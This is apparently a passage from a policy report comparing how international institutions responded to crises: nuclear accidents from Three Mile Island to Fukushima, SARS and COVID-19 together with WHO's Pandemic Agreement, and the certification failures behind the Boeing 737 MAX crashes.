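Neither treaty sets a penalty or contains rules on how to build or run a reactor, and a state can exempt itself from arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins the notification convention. The conventions also did not settle who should pay for the damage from Chernobyl. West European governments estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation.

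The notification convention might not have made Moscow report the Chernobyl accident sooner. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, said the report was delayed because officials had not understood how large the accident was or that the contamination would cross the border. If that was true, the duty to notify might not have applied in the first hours. Asked whether the convention would have led to earlier notification, Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times. The difference would have been mainly political, since a government that broke the treaty would still have faced no penalty.

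### WANO and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The power companies took on some of what the treaties had left out. In May 1989 nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. The companies had a strong commercial reason to watch each other, because an operator could lose business over a mistake at another company's plant. In 1979, the year of Three Mile Island, customers worldwide ordered eight new reactors and cancelled fourteen. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors.

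Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led American companies to create INPO, and the worse accident at Chernobyl gave companies elsewhere a reason to copy it. This was an unusual route to international coordination, and no parliament had to ratify it. But the arrangement depends on companies continuing to join, and Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several American nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO. They may have less to lose from an industry-wide loss of trust than a utility with a dozen old reactors, or they may think INPO's methods don't suit new designs.

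Governments took longer to agree on a general safety treaty, which the IAEA's staff had wanted since the 1960s. The German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed one in September 1991. Negotiators finished the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Each party must have a nuclear regulator that is separate from any body promoting nuclear power, and must review the safety of its existing plants. A party that cannot bring a plant up to standard must close it as soon as practically possible, which leaves much room for delay.

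Enforcement of the Convention on Nuclear Safety is weak. Each government writes a report on its own compliance, and the others discuss it at meetings held at least every three years. The drafters left out the IAEA's technical codes because they worried about locking in standards that would need to change. They also did not provide for safety inspectors. The agency's founders had expected inspectors to check compliance with its safety standards, at least in projects that used IAEA materials or help. The Board gave up that idea in 1976 and did not revive it after Chernobyl, despite Gorbachev's letter.

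The agency's advisory work did expand. Before Chernobyl, most of its operational safety reviews had been in developing countries, but four of the six countries that requested one in 1986 were industrialised. Blix hoped to reach 20 reviews a year by 1988. According to Fischer, the number rose to 11 in 1989, then fell to between five and seven a year in the early 1990s.

### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

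On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down and about 160,000 people fled. An early Japanese estimate put the radiation released into the air at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, according to the Diplomatic Courier article *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. Other countries suffered little direct harm.

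Ministers met at the IAEA in June, and in September all member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. The plan was not binding, but of the parties to the 1994 convention that had nuclear plants, nearly all reassessed them or promised to, often by testing how they would cope with a long loss of power. No treaty followed, partly because Fukushima did not expose an obvious gap in international law the way Chernobyl had. Countries already had a duty to warn each other.

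Switzerland thought the rules on reactor design still had a gap. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention that would have required countries to build new plants with the aim of preventing accidents and avoiding long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to assess existing plants against that aim to find improvements. The proposal had a clear text, and at a 2014 meeting two thirds of the parties voting chose to call a diplomatic conference.

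The amendment failed because the United States and Russia opposed it. Swissinfo reported that they worked together against it even though their relations were at a low point over Ukraine. The United States generated the most nuclear power of any country, and Russia exported the most reactors. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, and many governments feared the cost of refitting them. Opponents also argued that ratification would take years (Nasralla, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, 2015). This objection was reasonable, since safety work could start sooner without a treaty, but it applies to almost any binding agreement.

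On 9 February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). It includes much of the Swiss wording for new plants, but for old plants it covers only improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Governments agreed to report on their progress at later review meetings. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* reports that Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, called the declaration a success. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes another statement in which he admitted that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". The European Union had already adopted its own binding rules on upgrading old reactors in July 2014, so the stricter standard became law only there.

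### How much the IAEA explains

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm abroad | None | Fallout across Europe | Little |
| Text to work from | Outline proposals | Published guidelines | Swiss amendment |
| Cost of the proposed treaty | Low | Low | High for old reactors |
| Position of leading nuclear states | Several resisted | In favour | US and Russia opposed |
| Response | Guidelines and voluntary reviews | Two conventions in five months | Action plan and declaration |

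Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are the closest thing here to an experiment. The IAEA proposed treaties on the same two subjects after each accident, and governments refused in 1979 but agreed in 1986. The agency existed both times, so its existence cannot explain the difference. The most obvious cause is the fallout across Europe in 1986, which led voters to demand notification that had previously been a courtesy. It also showed governments that had thought guidelines were enough the harm of having no treaty.

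Soviet politics also mattered. In November 1986 Blix told a British minister that Soviet cooperation had been essential to the agency's safety review and would not have come even three years earlier, according to Henderson's *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix* (1986). Blix was talking about the review, not the conventions, but it is hard to imagine a Soviet government rejecting the review and agreeing to the conventions. The guidelines probably mattered less. They gave the experts a text that both blocs already knew, which helps to explain how they finished in under four weeks, but a short treaty on warning neighbouring countries would not have been hard to write from scratch.

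The Option Space makes a good case that other forums would have been slower. A veto could have blocked action in the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union was not a member of the OECD, and even the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated unusually fast, took 14 months. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which also had lawyers who could draft treaties and technical experts whom both sides trusted. But by mid-May the G7 and Gorbachev both wanted international rules on reporting accidents. They would probably have found somewhere else to negotiate a treaty that required little of them, perhaps a year or two later and with fewer countries. If so, there was a treaty because governments wanted one, and the IAEA accounts for much of the speed and breadth of the response.

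Governments also shared an interest in protecting the nuclear industry. *Japan downplayed Chernobyl concerns* (The Japan Times, 2017) reports that, according to diplomatic records Japan released that year, the country had the words "radiation" and "concerns" removed from a draft G7 statement in 1986. At the September conference, many delegations said the conventions would help restore public confidence in nuclear power. Notification did this at almost no cost to the industry, but the Swiss amendment could have cost it billions, so the same interest then gave governments a reason to oppose a treaty.

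More capacity at the IAEA did not reliably produce stronger law. By 2011 the agency had more safety programmes than in 1986, an established system of reviews and three conventions to build on, yet the response to Fukushima was weaker. None of the accidents happened while the agency was in serious decline, so they are only indirect evidence about institutional decay. The agency came closest to such a decline in September 1982, when the United States suspended its participation after other members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States returned the following year. If Chernobyl had exploded that autumn, with the Americans absent and Leonid Brezhnev still in power, the IAEA would have had much the same experts and lawyers, but governments would probably not have agreed to negotiate a treaty.

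## SARS and COVID-19

When COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, was weaker than the IAEA had been before any of the reactor accidents. Its members had given it more legal authority since 2003, but it had little money it could spend freely and no right to enter a country uninvited. Its handling of two earlier epidemics had also damaged its reputation.

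### SARS and the 2005 regulations

The first known case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a dangerous form of pneumonia, occurred in southern China on 16 November 2002. The provincial government did not tell Beijing until 8 February 2003, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, and China obstructed WHO teams that wanted to investigate. The rest of the world first heard of the disease on 10 February from ProMED-mail, a non-governmental reporting network. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* notes that WHO's report came a day later.

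SARS killed nearly 800 people, but an international effort contained it within four months. It was easier to stop than COVID-19 because people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms.

When SARS broke out, the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on epidemics, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could use only information that governments gave it, and governments often kept quiet. WHO had been revising the regulations since 1995 (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). SARS gave this work considerable momentum (Broberg, 2020, *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*). The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote, adopted the new version in May 2005. This fits Kingdon's theory well, since WHO had been working on the proposal for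 eight years when SARS arrived.

The 2005 regulations cover any event that might be a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and notify WHO within another 24 if it might qualify. WHO may also use reports from journalists, researchers and charities. When WHO asks a government to verify such a report, the government must respond within 24 hours. If the director-general declares an emergency, WHO can issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and quarantine.

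Baker and Fidler describe an early test of the reporting criteria. British researchers applied a draft to 30 health events in England and Wales in 2003 and found that governments would have had to report 12 of them, including every one that might have become an international emergency. The criteria seemed to work, but it was less certain that governments would apply them when a report could hurt their economies, or that poorer countries could afford the necessary surveillance. The regulations gave countries until 2012 to build it, with possible extensions to 2016, but set aside no WHO money to help.

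### WHO's limits before 2020

The new rules improved WHO's ability to detect outbreaks much more than its ability to verify or enforce anything. WHO still could not inspect a country without the government's consent or penalise a government that hid an outbreak. Broberg points out that hiding one can be rational, especially for a poor country. Other states often respond to a report with travel and trade restrictions that WHO considers unjustified, so the reporting country loses tourists and exports while everyone else benefits from the warning.

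WHO also had little control over its own money. Membership dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and most of the rest came from voluntary contributions that donors had earmarked for specific programmes. An agency funded this way can have a large budget and still struggle to pay for disease surveillance in years without a major outbreak.

WHO's reputation suffered twice. In April 2009 it declared its first international emergency, over swine flu, and critics accused it of causing unnecessary fear. In 2014 critics said it had declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa far too late. According to Broberg, later reviews of the Ebola response were unanimously critical, and some suggested that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated effort might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

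Debre and Dijkstra note in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (2021) that WHO gained authority after both SARS and Ebola because those crises had exposed its shortcomings. By 2020 its mandate was wider than in 2003, but governments had become used to ignoring its recommendations.

### The first months of COVID-19

WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. With SARS, almost three months passed between the first known case and WHO's first public report. Detection of COVID-19 was still imperfect, since the first infections probably occurred in November or December, but most governments had a formal warning before they had many cases.

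Governments did not coordinate their responses to COVID-19. WHO advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but governments closed their borders anyway, and many banned or limited exports of masks and other medical supplies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., Chatham House, 2026) describes how far national policies diverged, from mass screening and compulsory quarantine in China to largely voluntary measures in Sweden. Ignoring WHO was not always a mistake, as New Zealand closed its border and controlled the disease well at first. But export bans left countries without their own factories short of supplies, and each government made these decisions with little regard for the others.

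Governments also disagreed about the origin of the virus. It might have spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and a WHO team did not reach the city to investigate until January 2021. The Option Space contrasts this with Chernobyl, where the fallout clearly came from a Soviet reactor, and argues that the uncertainty was a notable barrier to cooperation. This seems right about the politics, but countries could share masks or vaccines without knowing where the virus came from, just as experts drafted the Chernobyl conventions without needing to know why the reactor had exploded. The dispute probably harmed cooperation most by drawing WHO into the quarrel between the United States and China.

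President Trump accused WHO of favouring China, suspended American funding in April 2020 and gave formal notice of withdrawal in July. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, before the one-year notice period ended. WHO lost the support of its largest donor for a time, but governments had already closed their borders and stopped exports by then, so the American notice cannot explain those decisions.

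Wilkinson and colleagues blame the poor response to COVID-19 partly on WHO's earlier weakness, and partly on politicised expertise, disputed causes and governments that put national interests first. These factors were all present at once, so COVID-19 alone cannot show which mattered most. A stronger WHO might have got investigators into Wuhan sooner, but it would probably have struggled to stop a frightened government from keeping masks for its own hospitals.

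### COVAX

The largest attempt at a joint response was COVAX, a programme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and distribute them fairly around the world. WHO set it up in 2020 with UNICEF, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research.

| Date | COVAX's target | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | Up to 100 million | 38 million |
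| End of 2021 | 2 billion | About 950 million |
| December 2023 | No new target | Nearly 2 billion |

The March figures come from *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. The 950 million estimate comes from a COVAX participant interviewed for *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*, and it is consistent with *COVID-19 Vaccines*, which dates the billionth dose to 15 January 2022. COVAX came close to its original target about two years late, when most of the danger had passed.

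Richer countries got COVID-19 vaccines much earlier. Of the first 700 million doses given worldwide, 87% went to people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2% to people in low-income countries. At the end of 2021 the vaccination rate was 75% in high-income countries and below 2% in some low-income ones, according to *What vaccine inequity has taught us*.

COVAX could not prevent this because its rules let rich countries make their own deals with manufacturers, and they bought large quantities before sharing any. In the spring of 2021, India, COVAX's intended main supplier, stopped most vaccine exports as its own cases rose. Patents also limited who could make the vaccines. India and South Africa proposed waiving them in October 2020, and more than 100 countries eventually agreed, but COVAX took no firm position. A waiver might not have added many doses in 2021, since new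 manufacturers would also have needed equipment and know-how.

COVAX was still worthwhile. Gavi (2023), which helped run it, reports an estimate that it helped avert at least 2.7 million deaths in the 92 poorer economies eligible for free vaccine doses. WHO and its partners organised a worldwide programme within months, but they had no means of making governments wait their turn for vaccines.

### Joint purchasing and borrowing in the European Union

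The European Union also started badly. Its members closed their borders to each other, and France and Germany restricted exports of masks when Italy badly needed them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, later offered Italy a "heartfelt apology". But within months the Commission, which is the EU's executive, was negotiating vaccine contracts for all 27 member states. The EU also set up a €100 billion scheme to support people at risk of unemployment and a €750 billion recovery fund financed by joint borrowing.

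The EU had much less authority over health than over trade or competition. But the Commission had a large staff and the right to propose laws, and member states were used to settling disputes over money in Brussels, so the EU could apply capacity built for other fields to the pandemic. Member states also had unusually strong reasons to help each other, because they shared a market and most shared a currency. An economic collapse in Italy would have hurt Germany too. As with the IAEA after Chernobyl, governments probably wanted a joint response because of their shared interests, and managed one so quickly because the institutions already existed. They still fought hard over the recovery fund.

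Coordination within Europe did not always help the rest of the world. The EU bought its vaccines outside COVAX, and in January 2021 it began requiring manufacturers to get permission before exporting doses. Buying together kept 27 countries from bidding against each other, but it also made them a stronger competitor for scarce doses and helped fragment the global supply.

### Debre and Dijkstra's study of 75 organisations

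Debre and Dijkstra tested whether capacity made a difference across a much larger group of 75 major international organisations. They used the organisations' websites to record what each did about COVID-19 between March and June 2020. They then scored each organisation from 0 (no response) to 5 (took on new tasks and created new policy instruments, such as funds or coordination tools).

Of 75 organisations, 22 did nothing or only issued statements. Another 35 kept to their existing tasks and instruments. The Universal Postal Union, for example, analysed the disruption to international mail and shared advice. The remaining 18 took on new tasks or created new instruments. The International Monetary Fund offered new short-term loans, and WHO began managing supply chains with the World Food Programme.

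Organisations with more staff tended to score higher, even after Debre and Dijkstra controlled for the number of member states, the number of COVID-19 cases in those states and several other factors. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large secretariat can reassign staff to a crisis, is more likely to have relevant experts and can put forward proposals when member states are not meeting. Organisations with a broad mandate also did more than specialised ones. The formal power to set the agenda may have helped, but the evidence for that was weaker. Neither budget nor the political experience of an organisation's head had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis. But exact budgets were missing for 29 of the 75 organisations, and when Debre and Dijkstra estimated them, budget became weakly significant.

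They mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities when they write that an organisation with ten times as many staff had a 1.6 times higher probability of responding at all. The coefficient on the logarithm of staff size is 0.495, and $e^{0.495} \approx 1.64$ is the factor by which the odds rise. That factor applies to a tenfold difference in staff only if they used base-10 logarithms. If they used natural logarithms, which are more common, the odds would rise by a factor of $10^{0.495} \approx 3.1$. With ten times the staff, an organisation that had an even chance of responding would then have a chance of about 76%, compared with about 62% if the logarithms were base-10. In both cases, having more staff was associated with a stronger response.

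Debre and Dijkstra also found no significant effect from having both the United States and China as members. This is only weak evidence that rivalry between the two does not matter, because the standard error in the model that includes staff is so large that joint membership could have cut the odds of a stronger response by almost three quarters or raised them more than fivefold. They also call the measure crude.

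The study measures whether organisations expanded, and it stresses that expansion is not the same as effectiveness. WHO was among the 18 that expanded, although many people thought its initial response was slow or inadequate. Using websites as a source may also have favoured large organisations, which have the resources to publicise more of what they do. The EU's top score partly reflects its recovery fund, which EU leaders approved only in July, after the study period had ended.

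More importantly for the question of decay, the study compares organisations by size, not by whether they were growing or shrinking. A body that had fallen from 9,000 staff to 7,000 would still count as very large. Its closest evidence on decline is two examples. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, did little after years of tight budgets, and the World Trade Organization did little while its director-general was stepping down. Debre and Dijkstra think these problems may have held the two organisations back, but two cases cannot establish that.

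### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, WHO's members tried to repair the system by amending the 2005 regulations in June 2024. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, called a "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for applying the rules. They took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but the United States rejected them. WHO still has no power to penalise a country, or to inspect one without its consent.

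Governments had also decided in December 2021 to negotiate a separate pandemic treaty, and the negotiations took more than three years. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. WHO describes the Pandemic Agreement as legally binding, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that provisions on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding are missing or non-binding.

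The treaty is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, donating at least half of that. The annex is supposed to prevent a repeat of 2021, when poor countries had to wait for doses.

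The pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement was due in May 2026, but the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival models from the African countries and the EU. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be held, the terms for sharing them and when a company's obligations should begin. More than 80 states have proposed draft standard contracts. Governments still disagree over whether the annex should contain full contracts or only minimum requirements, which would leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when talks resumed in September, nearly all the regional blocs that spoke brought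 up contracts.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, doubts that the basic bargain can work. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that a country gains little leverage by threatening to withhold pathogens, because companies can often get them elsewhere, and that proving which sample a company used may be impractical. He proposes that governments impose the obligations when they authorise a vaccine for sale. This would be easier to enforce, but it would depend on the countries with the largest markets, which have less to gain from sharing vaccines.

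*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round brought positions closer but produced no consensus, and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. Meanwhile, another Ebola epidemic has become an international emergency. By November 2026 it had lasted more than six months, and cases had more than doubled in three months (International Health Policies, *IHP news 907*, 2026). That month, governments repeated their commitment to finish the PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). So the epidemic has not noticeably sped up the negotiations.

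### A treaty without the United States

President Trump ordered a second withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. According to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026), WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34. WHO also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, about a quarter, according to an internal document cited in the same article. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called 2025 the hardest year in the organization's history. In September 2026 he denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to РИА Новости's *В ВОЗ заявили,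 что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

These losses began well before the current Ebola emergency, so unlike the 2020 withdrawal notice, they meet the test for institutional decay. They may have made the outbreak worse, but its growth alone does not show that, because the 2014 epidemic also spread rapidly while the United States was a WHO member.

If enough countries ratify the Pandemic Agreement, the result will be partial consolidation, with one set of rules that binds most of the world but not the United States, the largest drug market. American companies could still take part, because the planned contracts would be between WHO and manufacturers. But in a pandemic the US government could stop those companies from exporting vaccines, as India did with its own manufacturers in 2021, and the treaty would not oblige it to allow exports. Without the United States, the agreement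 could therefore do a good deal to help countries share samples and data, but less to supply them with vaccines.

WHO's other members adopted a pandemic treaty even though the United States had already announced that it was leaving WHO. They went further than the parties to the nuclear safety convention did in 2015, when those countries dropped a binding amendment because the United States and Russia opposed it. But WHO's members have not yet agreed on the treaty's annex, which covers what drug companies must give up. The American exit does not explain all of the delay, since the EU and the African countries are still divided over the annex.

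## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Civil aviation depends more on a few national regulators, above all the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), than on international bodies like the IAEA and WHO. Most countries used to accept the FAA's approval of a new American airliner with little further checking. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and inquiries found that the FAA had approved a flight control system it did not properly understand. The weakness was inside a lead regulator, and other countries learned of it only after relying on its judgement.

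### How certification worked before 2018

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, an authority must certify that it meets safety rules. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of this work. Other countries generally accept the result under bilateral agreements (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). All of them are supposed to follow the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large passenger jets, so the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) do much of the checking for other countries.

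EASA examined the 737 MAX in a lighter process called validation. It concentrated on the main new features, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between European and American rules. EASA and the FAA both approved the aircraft in March 2017. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced his agency's role in projects the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). In September 2017 the two agencies agreed to accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement of their own, as AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reports.

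The FAA in turn relied on Boeing. American authorities have let private individuals inspect and test aircraft on their behalf since the 1920s, and in 2005 the FAA created a programme that delegates this work to whole companies. Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs for the FAA and were supposed to act independently of their employer. Congress encouraged delegation, and the FAA argued that it freed its specialists to concentrate on new and safety-critical technology.

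The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which affected how the aircraft pitched up in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer on the tail. MCAS took its readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. In September 2016, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing.

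Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure instead of a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Its pilot manual did not describe the system. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), MCAS was not adequately highlighted to EASA as new or critical. The FAA first received full details of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash.

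There were warnings about the FAA's oversight before the crashes. In 2015 government auditors found that it had no comprehensive way to determine how many staff it needed to supervise companies with delegated powers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did the FAA's checking, almost 40% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. These findings are better evidence that the FAA was weak than that it had become weaker. The strongest sign of decline is that delegation kept expanding while auditors doubted that supervision was keeping up.

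Foreign regulators apparently noticed none of this, since Europe was still extending its trust in late 2017. Other states may therefore keep trusting a regulator after it has weakened, which is a risk for any government that relies on American or British tests of AI models.

### Two crashes, and who acted first

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading had led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Whenever the pilots raised it, the system reset after five seconds and pushed again. On 7 November the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on countering such movements, and EASA adopted the order the same day.

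Later that month the FAA estimated that the existing design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The design's expected fatality rate was 2.68 per million flight hours, about 27 times what the agency considered acceptable. The FAA decided Boeing had to change the software, but it thought the new instructions would contain the risk until July 2019.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. According to the preliminary accident report, the pilots had followed the checklist and cut off the automatic stabilizer movements, but found that the manual wheel did not work.

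China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Its airlines had 96 of them, about a quarter of those delivered. Indonesia followed within hours. The same day, the FAA told foreign authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy and expected to require design changes by April. EASA grounded the 737 MAX on 12 March and also barred foreign airlines from flying it into or out of the EU. About two dozen other authorities, including those of Britain, India and Australia, had acted by the end of that day. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March, and by 18 March all 387 aircraft were grounded.

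| Authority | Grounded | Allowed back | Time grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | January 2023 | 46 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | 22 months |
| Brazil | 13 March 2019 | Late November 2020 | 20 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |

The two-day difference matters because the FAA had the closest access to Boeing and its design data. Other regulators would normally have waited for its decision, but this time they went against it. China's order alone might have looked political because it came during a trade dispute with the United States, but EASA's was much harder to dismiss.

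The order of events also affected how the grounding could end. A regulator that grounds an aircraft because the FAA has done so can lift the ban when the FAA does, but one that acted against the FAA's advice needs its own reasons for lifting it and the staff to develop them.

However, the groundings are weaker evidence of lost trust in the FAA than they first appear. EASA's reasons for grounding the aircraft included the similarities between the crashes, the aircraft's short time in service and the agency's lack of direct access to the investigation. A regulator that still trusted the FAA could have grounded the aircraft for those reasons. The FAA's reluctance to act without evidence might also have been defensible if it had not already estimated that the design would cause 15 crashes.

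### The multinational review

In the spring of 2019 the FAA invited foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight control system. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led a team of 28 people from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, the EU and Indonesia. They spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's records. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports their findings.

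The FAA office that supervised Boeing had delegated "a high percentage" of the approvals for the 737 MAX. It had too few specialists on the project, possibly because it lacked resources, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently judge the checks that Boeing proposed. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. The team recommended that the FAA review its staffing, protect those employees and share safety information with other countries as fully as possible after a fatal accident.

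Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. A committee of experts appointed by the US transport secretary reached a similar view in January 2020, and added that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with Boeing's engineering and secrecy, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

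A better-staffed FAA might still have missed the problem. The Justice Department charged Boeing with deceiving the agency about MCAS, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. But the FAA was easier to deceive because it depended on Boeing and had few people who could have noticed what was missing. In 2021 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, so stricter compliance with the old rules would not have been enough.

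AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among regulators. The review was also a sign that cooperation had survived, since the FAA had asked its foreign counterparts, including China's, to criticise its work. The regulators shared a diagnosis but kept for themselves the decision to let the aircraft fly again. The FAA told the review team that its findings would not inform that decision.

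### One American law and a separate European review

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act still let the FAA delegate work to company employees, but required the agency to approve those employees and made it illegal to put undue pressure on them. Manufacturers had to adopt formal systems for finding and managing safety risks. The Act also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to use delegation fully, and authorised more than $75 million for technical staff, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. Other countries depended on the US system but had no vote on these changes.

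The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checked the aircraft for itself. Within days of the grounding, it set four conditions for the aircraft's return, Wings Magazine reports. Regulators had to understand the accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes, pilots needed adequate training, and EASA had to complete its own wider review of the design. About 20 of its experts worked on this for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

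The extra work led EASA to set different requirements. It prohibited a type of high-precision airport approach because its simulator tests did not show that the aircraft could fly it safely enough after a sensor failure. It raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, which gave pilots one second instead of half a second to recognise a problem. It also made Boeing promise to improve the sensor system further and to fit the improvement to aircraft already in service.

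But EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA before the aircraft could return (Engineering News, 2021), so Boeing did not have to build a European version. The FAA, EASA, Canada and Brazil had evaluated the new pilot training together. Ky said that EASA had run its own tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us". For one type of failure, though, EASA relied partly on its partners' tests because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

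China took part in the 2019 review but did not accept the other regulators' conclusion. It wanted, among other things, clear findings from both crash investigations. In July 2021 it was still negotiating the terms of test flights with Boeing. Its ban lasted more than two years longer than the American one. The public evidence does not show how much of that delay was due to safety concerns and how much to poor relations with Washington.

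### Mutual acceptance since then

Ky told the European Parliament in 2021 that EASA would act more independently in assessing American aircraft. But the agreement with the United States stayed in force, and the FAA and EASA still accept some of each other's approvals without technical checks. They have also agreed on a simpler process for low-risk projects involving smaller aircraft, partly because both are short of staff. Closer scrutiny has therefore fallen mainly on designs where a mistake could kill the most people.

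The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, in October 2026 after years of delays. It was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). Existing 737 MAX aircraft must have an improved sensor system by October 2029. This is close to what EASA obtained from Boeing in January 2021, so the European demand will have taken almost nine years to reach the whole fleet.

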